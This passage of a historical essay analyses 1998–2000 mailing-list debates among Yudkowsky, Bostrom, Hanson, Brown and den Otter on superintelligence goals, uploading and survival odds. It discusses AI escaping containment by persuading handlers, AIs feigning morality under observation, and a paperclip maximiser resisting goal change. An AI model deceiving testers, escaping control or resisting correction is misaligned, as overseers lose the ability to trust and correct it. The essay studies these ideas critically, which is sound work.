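Brown's charge of mind control is weaker, because it assumes that the programmers would be overriding something the AI already wants. A subscriber called Samael pointed out that an AI would want nothing until someone gave it a goal. Brown (1998) answered that programmers would supply a fair number of initial assumptions, which the AI could discard "if it concludes they are false". But a goal, unlike an assumption about the world, can be false only if there are moral facts for it to contradict, so Brown's answer relied on Yudkowsky's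 premise after all.

### From knowing what is right to wanting it

The weakest part of the argument is Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence will act on the moral truths it discovers. Bostrom accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but wrote that whether it would care was "a different question", since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. On 6 December, Dan Fabulich (1998) argued that a superintelligence would start with goals of its own and would have to judge any proposed replacement by those goals. He could see no reason why intelligence should make it give up its own goals for the right ones.

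*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998) gives the fullest defence. It describes an AI with some goals that rest on reasons and others that are arbitrary. Each time the AI redesigns itself, the arbitrary goals may fade, and they will not return, because nothing the AI knows would lead back to them. It can always derive the reasoned goals again. Yudkowsky gave an 85 per cent chance that beyond some point the rational goals are certain to win, at least in any seed AI that humans could design. As a precedent, he pointed to intelligent people, himself included, who had replaced the goals that evolution gave them.

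At most this shows that goals without reasons tend to wear away. For the right goal to replace them, the AI must already be disposed to adopt whatever goal has the best reasons behind it. Yudkowsky's design had that disposition, so his conclusion may hold for an AI built to his plan, but it does not follow for superintelligences in general. The argument about a mind with no goals has the same problem, because a mind that ranks its options by expected value and takes the best already has an inclination that somebody must build in. Yudkowsky did list superintelligences with arbitrary goals as a possibility in *Singularity Analysis*, but rated it "very slightly plausible".

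Moral internalism is the philosophical view that judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motive to do it. (Yudkowsky's "Externalism" is a claim about where moral truth lies, not about motives.) Yudkowsky later gave up the step from judgment to motive. The economist Caplan (2016), replying to him point by point, quotes him as holding that "moral internalism is false".

### If there are no moral truths

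Yudkowsky never said that he had proved LA1. When Hal Finney asked on 4 December whether absolute morality really existed, Yudkowsky replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know", and called it a hope. The following month he suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI". He hoped that superintelligences would all make the same choices, or would at least all reject certain choices as wrong. But that definition makes anything a superintelligence does right, so its doing right would give the rest of us no reason to welcome it.

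Yudkowsky expected little to happen if it turned out that nothing has value. In *Singularity Analysis*, a superintelligence that becomes certain of this loses its interim goal and becomes inactive, an outcome he summed up as "Who cares?" The calculation with p covers only this case. Dubrovsky (1998) pointed out that moral answers might differ from one observer to another, so a person could still act wrongly by the standard that applied to him. Yudkowsky (1998) conceded this the next day, but thought that no theory of that kind was both as plausible as his own and a strong argument against the singularity.

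Fabulich's version is harder to dismiss. Even without an objective morality, people prefer some outcomes to others, and many find their lives meaningful, so their preferences do not cancel out of the sum. If values are only preferences, a superintelligence will pursue its own interests, and building one without regard to its goals risks everything people care about. Yudkowsky's fallback was that if there are no real answers, his are "as good as anyone's". That would excuse him for acting as if real answers existed, but it gives nobody else a reason to join him. The danger from nanotechnology and the difficulty of keeping rules intact in self-modifying code would remain, but neither is a reason to expect a superintelligence to treat people well.

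Yudkowsky changed his position gradually. In February 1999 Bostrom proposed respect for human rights as a starting value, which the AI could revise if it discovered an objective morality. Yudkowsky said that he would be happy with this "as a rational outcome of the debate", though he still feared that a conflict between built-in and discovered goals might drive the AI insane. In March he separated the Interim Goal System from objective morality and reworded the Prime Directive, which now called for programmers to spread goals through the AI's knowledge. On 14 September 2000 he told Samantha Atkins that, unlike two years before, he thought programmers could give an AI default goals to use if there was no "meaning of life". He now planned for the case where morality is subjective, which his 1998 calculation had left out, as well as the case where it is objective. He had some confidence that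 an AI could plan for both because he had made the same change in his own thinking.

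## The case for giving a superintelligence human-friendly goals in advance

Nick Bostrom wanted people to choose a superintelligence's goals before building it, and to choose ones that would protect humans. He and Yudkowsky expected such a machine to be immensely powerful, but disagreed about whether its makers could determine its goals. They argued about this in December 1998 and again from late February to early March 1999, and Brown and Hanson joined in.

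### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Bostrom distinguished between recognising what is right and caring about it. On 6 December he wrote that the weight people give to moral considerations when they plan depends on how altruistic they already are, and he concluded that designers should "build in strong moral drives". Yudkowsky quoted this line in his reply the same day. Bostrom also wanted to link those drives to a moral system that places a high value on human survival, and he openly gave self-interest as his reason.

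Yudkowsky thought this was inconsistent. If a sufficiently intelligent mind can recognise good and bad for itself, why give it a particular set of values? On 7 December Bostrom explained that the machine's intelligence would solve a problem of interpretation. People have a moral system even if nobody has written it down, because it is implicit in how they use words such as "good" and "right". A superintelligence could work out what that system is and how people mean it to apply to particular cases. It would still need a reason to care, and so people had two things to do:

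1. Define a moral system that places great value on their own survival and on their gradual change into posthumans.
2. Give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by that system.

Neither step requires morality to be objective. In a message of 9 December that Dubrovsky later quoted, Bostrom wrote that he was not claiming that ethics contains objective truths. His plan required only that people know roughly what they value, while Yudkowsky's required a moral truth for the machine to find.

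Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if the designers got the values wrong. "Then possibly we're fucked," Bostrom answered, though he thought the risk was slim and that safeguards could make it smaller. As a safeguard, he proposed that designers add a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by a democratic decision, rather than fix in advance how it must treat humans.

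The override would let people correct a mistake once they noticed it, which a fixed rule would not. But someone would have to decide who counts as a human descendant and may vote, and a superintelligence that wanted a particular result could probably talk the voters into it. The override protects people only if the machine wants them to decide freely, so it can supplement good goals but not replace them.

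Bostrom's "moral insurance" argument was meant for someone who, like Yudkowsky, doubted that human survival was morally important, and it depended on sparing humanity taking few resources. Bostrom admitted that a few humans who refused to upload might waste resources, but he argued that the universe has enough for everyone. If the doubter was mistaken, he argued, the loss would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. If sparing humanity took a millionth of everything a superintelligence could use, even a modest chance that human lives matter would justify it. Yudkowsky had put the chance that human awareness is a good thing at 40 per cent.

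Bostrom added that people should protect themselves even if doing so were slightly immoral, simply because they want to survive. He would not vote for a policy under which people engineered their own martyrdom. This argument rests on the wish to survive rather than on morality, so it would not persuade anyone who distrusted that wish, as Yudkowsky did.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's most vivid objection was that a superintelligence ordered to keep humans alive would need a definition of "human", and one that was too rigid could rule out any change. In his example, people live for "billions and trillions and googolplexes of years" while the machine forbids them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom, and they scream without end. He wrote that he would prefer a quick death. He also asked what the machine would do if two of its values conflicted, and suggested that it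 might remove the source of the conflict, possibly humans themselves.

The example is a serious problem for literal rules, because a machine can follow an instruction exactly and still produce something that the people who wrote it would hate. A more powerful machine would make the result worse. The example is less damaging to Bostrom's 7 December proposal, because he expected the machine to understand how people meant their values to apply, and nobody means "keep humans alive" to include endless torment. Yudkowsky did show that designers also need to make the machine want to follow the intention behind the words, which Bostrom had not yet stated as a separate requirement.

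Yudkowsky also relied on his claim that mistakes in the original goals either cancel out or build up. If they built up, he wrote, the AI's intelligence and its insanity would reinforce each other. At best people would then live among "twisted, insane genies" that obeyed every order, and at worst in a hell beyond anyone's imagination.

Yudkowsky left out the possibility that a machine could pursue a slightly wrong goal forever without the goal getting any more wrong. The error would still be dangerous, because the damage grows with the machine's power.

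Yudkowsky gave "AI coercions", his term for values imposed from outside, a 1 per cent chance of working, but that figure covered only the constraints on the AI. People who made themselves superhumanly intelligent would be just as dangerous as the AI, and unconstrained. Society would therefore have to forbid intelligence enhancement or impose the same constraints on human minds. The need to make constraints on humans last as well would reduce the overall chance by "another factor of 100", to one in ten thousand.

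He gave no calculation for either figure, so they show little more than how pessimistic he was. Even a 1 per cent chance would be worth taking if the only alternative were certain extermination. He rejected the attempt because he thought failure could be worse than extermination, but a reader who expects failure to mean a quick death has no reason to agree with him. He also mentioned raising everyone's intelligence in step, but he thought people would then merge into a singleton, a single power in charge of the world, and that the Amish would have to be forced to take part. Bostrom replied that such a merger could easily happen without any synchronisation.

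Much of the disagreement was about coercion. John Clark, another subscriber, argued that fixing certain actions into an AI would be more likely to drive it insane, and that nobody can outwit a vastly superior mind. On 8 December Bostrom answered that he did not want to outwit it. He proposed choosing the values of superintelligences so that they would not want to hurt people, just as a society in which nobody wants to commit crimes needs no police. Such an AI would not be like a prisoner waiting to escape, but Bostrom did not explain in that answer how to program values into it.

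### Hanson's proposal to breed well-behaved AIs

Brown (1998) argued that bugs would defeat any moral module and that people could only teach an AI to work out its own rules. On 9 December, Robin Hanson (1998) replied that people "could do a little more". He suggested creating many different AIs, observing how they treated each other in contained environments, and repeatedly selecting the ones whose behaviour people judged to be moral. Once the behaviour looked stable, people could release the AIs into the wider world.

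The proposal avoids Brown's difficulty because nobody has to write a correct moral module or predict how the code will change, just as dog breeders can select for temperament without understanding the brain. But Hanson himself saw a weakness. He expected evolutionary pressures to act on the AIs again after their release, so people could count on continued good behaviour only if most other creatures also behaved well and rewarded it. This arrangement might work among many AIs of similar strength, but it would fail if one became powerful enough not to need the others' goodwill.

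Brown objected within about an hour that an AI even slightly more intelligent than people would recognise the test and pretend to be moral. The objection is strong because the test selects AIs by their behaviour, and both a moral AI and a calculating one would behave well under observation.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI people can safely contain is not one that threatens humanity, so testing it does not help with the real danger. He also predicted that if people tried the same scheme with genuine superintelligences, at least one would go mad, break out and destroy the planet. He claimed that this multiplied the risk by a hundred, and said he would rather have had "three million lines of Asimov Laws written in COBOL", an old business programming language. Simple arithmetic partly supports him, because if each of a hundred AIs independently had a 1 per cent chance of breaking out, the chance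 that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent.

That calculation does not apply to an experiment on weaker AIs. Hanson pointed out the next day that superpowers will develop from smaller powers. While only the smaller ones exist, people might try to make them moral and hope that their descendants inherit some of that morality. He added that laws written in code have the same limitation, because people can put them only into a small power and then hope that the larger one it becomes will not want to remove them. Bostrom's plan also depends on inheritance, unless people can give goals to a machine that is already superintelligent.

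### Whether the goals would last

The argument resumed in February 1999, when members were discussing the wording of an FAQ about superintelligence. Brown repeated his charge of mind control and added that any sentient being must be free to question its values. On 24 February Bostrom replied that he was happy to let the AI think about morality and even change its fundamental values, because it "will not *want* to change them". He wrote that he was almost tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference that one would not want to change.

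If he had adopted that definition, his claim would have been true by definition, and the open question would have been whether an AI has any such preferences. On 2 March Yudkowsky denied that anything in a mind is both unchanging and given the highest priority in choosing goals. He had already offered himself as evidence on 28 February, when he wrote that his own fundamental value had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to doing what is right. He thought people change fundamental values whenever they change religion.

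Bostrom gave three answers on 1 March. First, fundamental values can change without a rational decision, as they may at puberty. Second, what people call their fundamental values are often official policies rather than what drives them. Otherwise, many more people would accept torment and death for their ideals. Third, when people discover that two of their values conflict, they have to settle on some weighted combination, which shows that neither was fundamental on its own. He also thought that "do what is right" was nearly as empty as "do the best thing to do".

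Two days later Bostrom described an imaginary robot, RatioBot, to make the idea more exact. RatioBot moves around on a computer screen and has two parts. One is a long list that gives every possible state of the screen a numerical value. The other simulates every sequence of actions ten moves ahead and picks the one that leads to the highest value. RatioBotII has a third part, which looks further ahead and sets intermediate goals for the simulator to aim at. These goals can change as the robot learns to plan better, but the list, which contains its fundamental values, stays the same.

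RatioBot shows that a machine can become more intelligent without changing its final goals. Yudkowsky replied that humans, by contrast, treat a purpose as a claim that can be true or false, and give it up when its justification fails. Bostrom agreed that human minds are different, which left open whether a seed AI would be more like a human or RatioBot.

On 25 February, Yudkowsky argued that he could write an AI with no initial goals and that superintelligences probably have no goal systems at all, since goals are a peculiarity of how human minds are organised. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so goals are necessary by definition. He compared the AI to a cold but shrewd military commander, who can do without emotions but has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. This argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some aim at any given time, but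 not that the aim must stay the same.

Brown worried that an AI might reinterpret its values. It might start from "harming humans is wrong", extend the rule to all living things, conclude that killing a cow is equivalent to murder, and blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom wrote on 25 February that designers could easily avoid this by giving the AI an explicit desire to interpret all its values the way its creators intended. He thought the problem would be easier with a superintelligence than with a lesser machine, because people could state its values in ordinary language. When Brown asked what would happen once the AI decided to improve its own goals, Bostrom replied, "Improve according to what standard?"

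Bostrom's best reply to the cases of the cows and the people who scream for ever is to give the machine a desire to follow its makers' intentions. But this is harder than he suggested. A machine that understands ordinary language well enough to grasp what its makers mean already has goals of some kind, and by his own argument, understanding a request does not make it want to carry the request out. The designers would have to create the desire earlier, while the machine was still too simple to understand it. Bostrom proposed cruder measures for machines at that stage. On 24 February he wrote that house robots could have instincts that make certain harmful actions impossible for them. He also suggested that people could confine or closely monitor AIs of about human level. These measures limit what a machine does, but they leave open how designers would give it the right desire.

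Brown accepted on 26 February that an AI would not abandon the foundations of its morality overnight. He expected gradual adjustments that might take thousands of years to add up in a mind of human speed, but much less time in one that thinks hundreds or thousands of times faster. Yudkowsky argued more bluntly on 3 March that any facts, goals or reasoning methods people programmed in would be wrong, and that the AI would eventually replace them. Bostrom answered the next day that this was an open question, on which others, such as Moravec, disagreed with Yudkowsky. Bostrom himself felt that enough care could "probably" prevent mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate people. Neither man had experimental evidence, and Bostrom's more modest view that the question was open was better supported.

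### Why indifference would be enough

Brown had ended his message of 26 February by arguing that if posthumans finally adopted a morality that people dislike, it would be because people's own values naturally led there, and he asked whether anyone had a right to expect more. On 28 February Bostrom replied that the answer depended on how the AIs came to adopt that morality. If selection produced selfish AIs that did not care about human welfare, annihilated humanity and took its resources, he said, then people emphatically had a right to expect more.

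Yudkowsky agreed that "selfish, badly programmed" AIs of less than human intelligence should not wipe humanity out, because people might have intrinsic moral value. This is close to Bostrom's insurance argument. Bostrom then asked whether he would say the same about minds greater than human. Yudkowsky would not, and was content to let transhumans judge for themselves. He would still actively oppose any attempt to exterminate humanity, reasoning that a being intelligent enough to do it without making a horrible mistake could do it in spite of him. But a being could be powerful enough to overcome his opposition and still be wrong, or not care whether it was.

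On 25 March Yudkowsky put the question to the list as a comparison of two risks. One was that very advanced Powers might still be sensitive to their initial conditions, so it would matter who or what they started from. The other, the one that concerned him, was that some early transhuman might run amok first.

Brown was not much worried about either. He thought that a seed AI that could quickly become a Power by itself would move from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed. He could not see such a being "concerned about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". On 27 March Bostrom asked why not, and pointed out that if the Power is better off with these atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could be dead unless people had been wise enough to make it ethical.

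The word "slightly" matters because people would be safe only if a Power's need for their atoms were smaller than the trouble of taking them. Brown was probably right that a Power would have little need of the atoms in human bodies, or in the farms and cities people depend on. But the same abilities that make the atoms unimportant also make them easy to take, so Bostrom did not have to assume that the machine hates anyone.

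His argument of the previous December, that the universe has plenty of resources, is consistent with this. Abundance makes it easy for a generous being to spare people, but it gives an indifferent one no reason to. Brown could still have answered that a Power might leave for somewhere more interesting or find a source of energy that makes matter irrelevant. That is possible, but it would be strange for humanity to rely on it, given how little Brown claimed to know about what a Power would do.

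### From the list to the 2003 paper

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) presents the position Bostrom had worked out on the list, with some important changes. He argued that the first superintelligence may be able to bring about almost any outcome and block any interference, so its designers' choice of a top goal is extremely important. He thought that goal should be friendliness, and that at least all humans should get a significant share of the benefits. He also warned that designers might build the machine to serve only themselves or whoever was paying them, a danger that had hardly come up in his exchange with Yudkowsky.

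The paper argues more fully that goals last. A rational agent judges each option, including changing itself, by how it would affect the goals it has at that moment. If its top goal is X, and wanting Y instead would make X less likely, it will not choose to change. Bostrom wrote that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend.

In 1999 Bostrom had applied much the same reasoning to people, and Yudkowsky had replied by pointing to religious conversion. In 2003 Bostrom conceded that humans, with their competing drives, may have no top goal at all, so the argument need not apply to them. It does apply to a superintelligence with a clearly identified top goal, which he saw as a reason to build one that way. Hanson (1998) had already doubted that AIs would be so orderly, telling Brown on 14 December 1998 that many existing AI programs used conflicting goal systems,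 with another module to resolve the conflicts, and that few things were obvious about the design of advanced AI. Bostrom's recommendation accepts that other designs are possible, but it does not protect designers if the first team to succeed uses one.

The argument also covers only deliberate change, as Bostrom acknowledged. A machine that wants to stay friendly can still make a mistake while rewriting its own code, so Brown's point about bugs still holds. The same reasoning also implies that errors in a machine's goals would be permanent. The paper's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. In 1998 Yudkowsky had thought that a single badly made mind had a good chance of overcoming its faults and becoming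 sane, but if Bostrom is right about stable goals, it has almost no chance.

The paper describes a milder danger than Yudkowsky's nightmare of people who can never die or change. A superintelligence might create a "false utopia", which looks desirable today but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom no longer mentioned the democratic override, and instead suggested that people could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. This improves on his 1999 rule, because people's intentions can be foolish even when the machine understands them perfectly, but it needs a machine that is already friendly enough to give an honest estimate and act on it.

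Bostrom moved closer to Yudkowsky's views on two practical matters in the paper. In 1999 he had thought that confinement would be an adequate safeguard for AIs of about human level. By 2003 he warned that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, communicating only through text, might persuade its handlers to release it, and he cited an experiment of Yudkowsky's as preliminary evidence. He also concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could help them survive other dangers, above all nanotechnology. In December 1998 he had accepted building it quickly only as a rule of thumb. He cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for the term "friendliness", because by then his old opponent was also trying to work out how to give an AI good goals.

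On 6 December 1998 Bostrom mentioned that it might be possible to control a superintelligence by programming the right values into it, "but let's not go into that now". Yudkowsky answered, "Let's. Please. Now." The next day Bostrom said he hoped to write a paper on it during the Christmas holiday, but he does not appear to have published one. The 2003 article cites two of his earlier works, one on how long superintelligence will take to arrive and one on threats to human survival, but none on control. His posts of February and March 1999 contain much of what such a paper would have needed, and the 2003 article is the closest thing to that paper. It is six pages long, and Bostrom calls it a "cartoonish sketch" of a few selected ideas.

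Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote about the problem together. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft chapter for a Cambridge handbook that they circulated in 2011, includes a section on keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence.

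## The case for uploading ourselves before building AI

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about what goals to give a superintelligent AI. Den Otter did not want anyone to build one until people had become superintelligent themselves. He thought an AI might well kill everyone, and he said openly that he put his own survival first.

On 25 March 1999 den Otter wrote that any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat, because no human can predict what it will do. He would rather have no singularity at all than live at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", and he thought a rational person would delay it at almost any cost until he could take part. He would ignore objective morality if it required his death, so the dispute about moral truth hardly affected his position. His rule applied to kind AIs and superhuman neighbours as well as hostile machines.

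### The plan for a research centre

Den Otter first set out the plan on the list in September 1998. On the 7th, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he was willing to accept that the Powers might take people apart for their atoms, and asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater. About six hours later, den Otter replied that people could command the future if they reached superintelligence first. He wrote that only a handful of people understood what was coming, and that most of them were transhumanists, many with scientific or technical talent. He thought they should watch the key technologies (nanotechnology, AI, implants and brain-machine links), acquire wealth "by any effective means", and use it to set up a research facility to "uplift" humans by gradually uploading and improving them.

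Yudkowsky answered the next day: "We ain't got no money. We ain't got no power." He thought a nanotechnology company such as Zyvex could more plausibly claim an advantage, and that Extropians all working together would only slow things down. Each attempt to improve the brain would take at least a decade, he argued, because the treatment would have to start in infancy to be really effective. The first improved humans would build AIs anyway, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one.

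Den Otter conceded the point about money and made it the centre of his plan. On 9 September he called for a "Singularity Club" whose members would pool their resources, watch one another closely and all upload at the same moment, after which "all bets are off". He did not trust Zyvex or MIT with his life. "I want to be there when SI is born, nothing less." He admitted that the most probable outcome was failure and death, but thought he had nothing to lose by trying, which was also why he had signed up for cryonics. Den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, recommended a separate forum called transtopia for discussing practical preparations. The following March he explained that wealth mattered so much because he expected uploading never to reach the mass market. A few laboratories would build expensive prototypes, and the singularity would follow almost at once.

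The plan also needed AI researchers to wait. In March 2000 den Otter told Dan Fabulich that private individuals could approach the leading scientists and their funders, explain that the work might wipe out humanity, and negotiate a compromise such as mass uploading with the help of weak AI. If that failed, they would have to use "more, um, *coercive* means", which he left to the reader's imagination. He had already joked to Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky would not be hard to stop. Yudkowsky replied that a bullet would gain a few years at most and would also kill someone working on human intelligence enhancement, and he compared the idea to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

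### What the two men agreed on

On 12 March 2000, *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) reopened the argument some months after it had stopped. A day later Yudkowsky listed the points he and Otter appeared to agree on. One was that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. Another was that nobody knows whether such minds acquire motives of their own or keep the ones they started with, which he called "momentum". It followed that an AI's motives are a coin flip, so it might be nice or might wipe people out.

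Den Otter had explicitly agreed about coercion earlier that day. When he answered the list on 15 March, he cut the points of agreement and marked the gap "[snip agreement]", so he did not dispute the coin flip either. But he probably expected worse than even odds. The previous August he had written that the question was ultimately unknowable, and that if superintelligences act on reason, the chance of benevolence should be "a lot lower than 50%".

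The agreement left room for programmers to influence an AI without coercing it. Yudkowsky now proposed a Sysop, an AI that would run the physical world's resources by fixed rules, protect everyone and let den Otter upload safely. He argued that if no objective goal existed to replace its instructions, the Sysop would follow them because it had nothing better to do. Den Otter feared that a fault or some unknown process in its alien mind would make it abandon them.

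Yudkowsky claimed that anyone who survived the first few hours would be "safe forever". Den Otter answered that those hours might be millions of years for such a fast mind, and that a longer life always means more chances for something to go wrong, which he called "pretty much a mathematical certainty". The mathematics does not support him, because if the risk of failure is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long the AI runs. Yudkowsky expected the risk to fall because he thought the basic rules of reasoning about goals were finite, so an AI would soon finish working them out. That was a guess, since nobody had ever observed a self-improving mind.

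### Whether uploading could work the first time

Den Otter proposed testing uploading on rodents, dogs and monkeys, then on a few humans, preferably people who did not understand what it would make possible. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant to grab "random derelicts off the street". On 1 August 1999 den Otter answered that "clueless" but eager volunteers would be easy to find, for example among serious gamers, and that the risk would be small if the procedure left the brain intact and switched consciousness back and forth. Keeping people ignorant so that they will not compete with you is a poor basis for consent. Yudkowsky's objection was practical. He thought that by the time anyone could run such tests in secret on one computer, AI would have become so easy that almost any project would succeed.

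A successful upload of an ape would suggest that the copying works, but it would reveal little about what happens when a mind becomes vastly more intelligent. Yudkowsky pressed Den Otter on that step. Den Otter answered that an upload could run slow copies of itself, change their settings, watch what happened, and adopt only the changes that turned out well. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed off. They might also be clever enough to hide what the changes had done to them. Den Otter thought researchers could perhaps remove the copies' free will, but then the copies would no longer be a fair test of what would happen to him.

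The two men were also thinking of different technologies. Yudkowsky took his date for uploading, 2040, from an analysis by Ralph Merkle. He believed it referred to a method that would destroy the brain and cost as much as a Manhattan Project to upload one person. Den Otter rejected such scans because he did not think the copy would be him. Yudkowsky thought den Otter would therefore have to wait until about 2060, when non-destructive uploading might be widely available. Den Otter hoped for a gradual route through implants, which he called "just fancy neurosurgery". Billy Brown, in a message that den Otter quoted in July 1999, also recommended starting with neural interfaces, but because he thought uploading was much harder than its supporters realised.

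Yudkowsky doubted that a human mind could survive the upgrade at all. On 26 March 2000 he pointed out that patients with damage to the right side of the brain can be paralysed on the left without knowing it, and invent excuses for not moving the limb. A person whose upgrade went wrong might likewise not notice. A seed AI would at least be designed for change. Den Otter saw no reason to trust it more than the fallible people who had written it. Both objections are sound, but they don't settle which kind of mind would be more likely to go wrong.

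### Whether nanotechnology would come too early

In the July 1999 thread on IA versus AI, den Otter called the plan to build an AI and hope for its benevolence "reckless to the point of being suicidal". A subscriber identified only by his address, paul@i2.to (1999), in *IA vs. AI*, agreed and said that the two of them seemed to be in the minority. Yudkowsky answered with a timetable that assumed progress would continue at its current rate: nanotechnology in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020, uploading in 2040, and uploading for average people in 2060. On that timetable, den Otter would have to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology for 45 years, keep Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40 years, and stop everyone from uploading early for 20 years.

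Den Otter corrected the arithmetic the next day. He wrote that the singularity would follow the first wave of uploads, so he needed to prevent a war for only 25 years and hold back AI for 20. Even on Yudkowsky's dates, he argued, nanotechnology would exist for five years before any AI, which would be ample time to destroy civilisation if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed. This weakens the claim that AI would rescue people in time, but den Otter's plan still required the longer wait.

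Den Otter also thought people could survive nanotechnology. They could flee into space or fight back, whereas nobody could hide from a superhuman AI. He argued that the world had gone more than fifty years with nuclear weapons and no nuclear war, and that even a full-scale one would leave most people alive. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear weapons are slow and expensive to build, and few countries have enough of them to damage the planet. A lone attacker with nanotechnology, the threat he had warned Hughes about in 1998, might have a complete arsenal within hours. He called a nuclear or nanotechnological war "damn near inevitable given enough time". His deadline has passed, and nobody has built Drexler's assemblers. Den Otter was right to distrust the date, but that does not show that the technology would be safe once built.

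### Whether people can trust rival uploaders

Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, suggested in March 1999 that candidates for uploading should take lie-detector tests and something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that the most dangerous people would pass, that they could bribe the investigators, and that a posthuman's ethics might bear no relation to those of the human it came from, so "even the most altruistic, benevolent person" could become a genocidal Power. This is a strong argument against Lorrey's tests, but it applies equally to the members of the Singularity Club.

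Den Otter's reasons for fearing AI were also reasons to fear other uploads. He argued in July 1999 that any rational superintelligence would shed altruism, seek total control and remove possible competitors. Max More disagreed because he thought superintelligences would gain from having more persons to deal with. Den Otter answered that above a certain level of personal power, the drawbacks of competition outweigh its benefits. If he was right, his fellow uploads would have strong reason to remove him.

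His answer was deterrence, on the model of mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Uploads of roughly equal strength would see that fighting was too risky and make a deal. Ordinary humans could not deter an AI, so he could consistently fear it more than his peers and write, "I'd rather fight a thousand peers than one massively superior Power anytime."

The plan works only if the uploads stay equal. Den Otter suggested that a "dumb" computer could run the uploading sequence and place each person in a separate capsule, to be shot into space. Yudkowsky objected that self-improvement speeds itself up, so the first person to get slightly ahead would pull away from the rest and take control. In 1999 den Otter had admitted that machines might keep people in step only up to a certain level, after which it would be "every upload for himself". The weakest part of his case was that he never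 explained how the group would get from that point to a stable balance of power.

### Where 30 per cent and 0.1 per cent came from

On 14 March 2000 Yudkowsky presented the argument as a choice between two boxes. He put the chance of survival at 30 per cent or more with box A, a Sysop, and at 0.1 per cent or less with box B, uploading without a Sysop. "Those are the facts," he wrote, and he told his readers to forget their instincts and emotions and compare the numbers.

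Den Otter asked Yudkowsky how he had got his two figures. Yudkowsky replied the next day, "30% I pulled out of thin air." The other figure came from symmetry. If a thousand people upload, their improvement runs away, and only one can win, then each has one chance in a thousand. This is each person's chance of winning once the technology exists, and it depends on the size of the group, so with ten uploaders it would be 10 per cent. Den Otter said the group would probably be much smaller than a thousand, and Yudkowsky answered that a smaller group would be less likely to obtain the technology.

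The 30 per cent was the estimated chance that a Sysop would work, which would save den Otter along with everyone else. On 18 March Yudkowsky gave up the exact number but defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent. He argued that a higher estimate would ignore how little people know and the lack of any sign of superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. A lower one would require more than 90 per cent confidence that either an AI would find hostile goals outside its programming or programmers could not give it stable goals, and he thought nobody knew enough to be that confident.

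The lower limit is less secure than it looks. Someone could think each of the two failures 70 per cent likely, and independent of the other, without claiming to know much. The chance of avoiding both would then be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Yudkowsky also did not apply the same standard to uploading. He gave it a chance of between 0.0000001 and 0.1 per cent, which means he was at least 99.9 per cent sure it would fail. He justified this by the number of things that would all have to go right, but a Sysop also needed several things to go right.

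Den Otter never worked out a figure of his own. In July 1999 he guessed that mass uploading would give everyone better than a 10 per cent chance of survival and the participants up to 50 per cent. By 26 March 2000 he had accepted 10 to 70 per cent for the AI as "reasonable enough", though somewhat optimistic, and claimed the same range for an upload because of deterrence. Yudkowsky allowed a 20 to 40 per cent chance that a balance between independent Powers would be stable, but denied that anyone could reach one from a basement laboratory.

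### Working through the decision

Someone who cares only about staying alive, and can make only one attempt, should choose the AI if the chance that it is benign is larger than the chance that they upload in time and survive the rivalry.

| Date | Figures from | p | q | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | Yudkowsky | 10% (pessimistic) | 1% (optimistic) | AI |
| July–August 1999 | den Otter | "a lot lower than 50%" | up to 50% | Uploading |
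| March 2000 | Yudkowsky | 10–70% | at most 0.1% | AI |
| March 2000 | den Otter | 10–70% | 10–70% | Undecided |

The last row makes uploading look better than it should, because den Otter's range applies to someone who has already become an upload. To get q, he had to multiply it by the chance that the technology arrives before a war or an AI does. Even if the rivalry left him a 40 per cent chance, the top of the range Yudkowsky allowed for a stable balance, uploading would beat a 30 per cent chance with AI only if the technology had more than a 75 per cent chance of arriving in time. The AI also had to arrive in time, but Yudkowsky's timetable put it twenty years before uploading.

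The comparison also depends on wanting only to survive. Yudkowsky calculated that a benign AI would give each person about 10^47 particles to compute with, while the sole winner among the uploads would get 10^56, a billion times as many. If the aim were to maximise the average number of particles, uploading would be the better gamble even at his lowest estimate of its chances, because a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^56 particles is worth 10^47 on average, more than a 70 per cent chance of 10^47. His conclusion therefore needs the further premise that a thousand times as much matter does not bring a thousand times as much fun. Den Otter accepted that survival mattered more than greed, so the two did not disagree on this point.

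Den Otter had a better argument than a single choice between boxes allows. He wanted to try uploading first and keep AI as a last resort, for example if self-copying machines were already eating the planet. Let d be the chance of dying along the way, whether in a war, through somebody else's AI or in a fight among uploads. If uploading neither succeeds nor kills him, he can still turn to the AI:

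Chance of survival, uploading first = q + (1 − q − d) × p

Chance of survival, AI now = p

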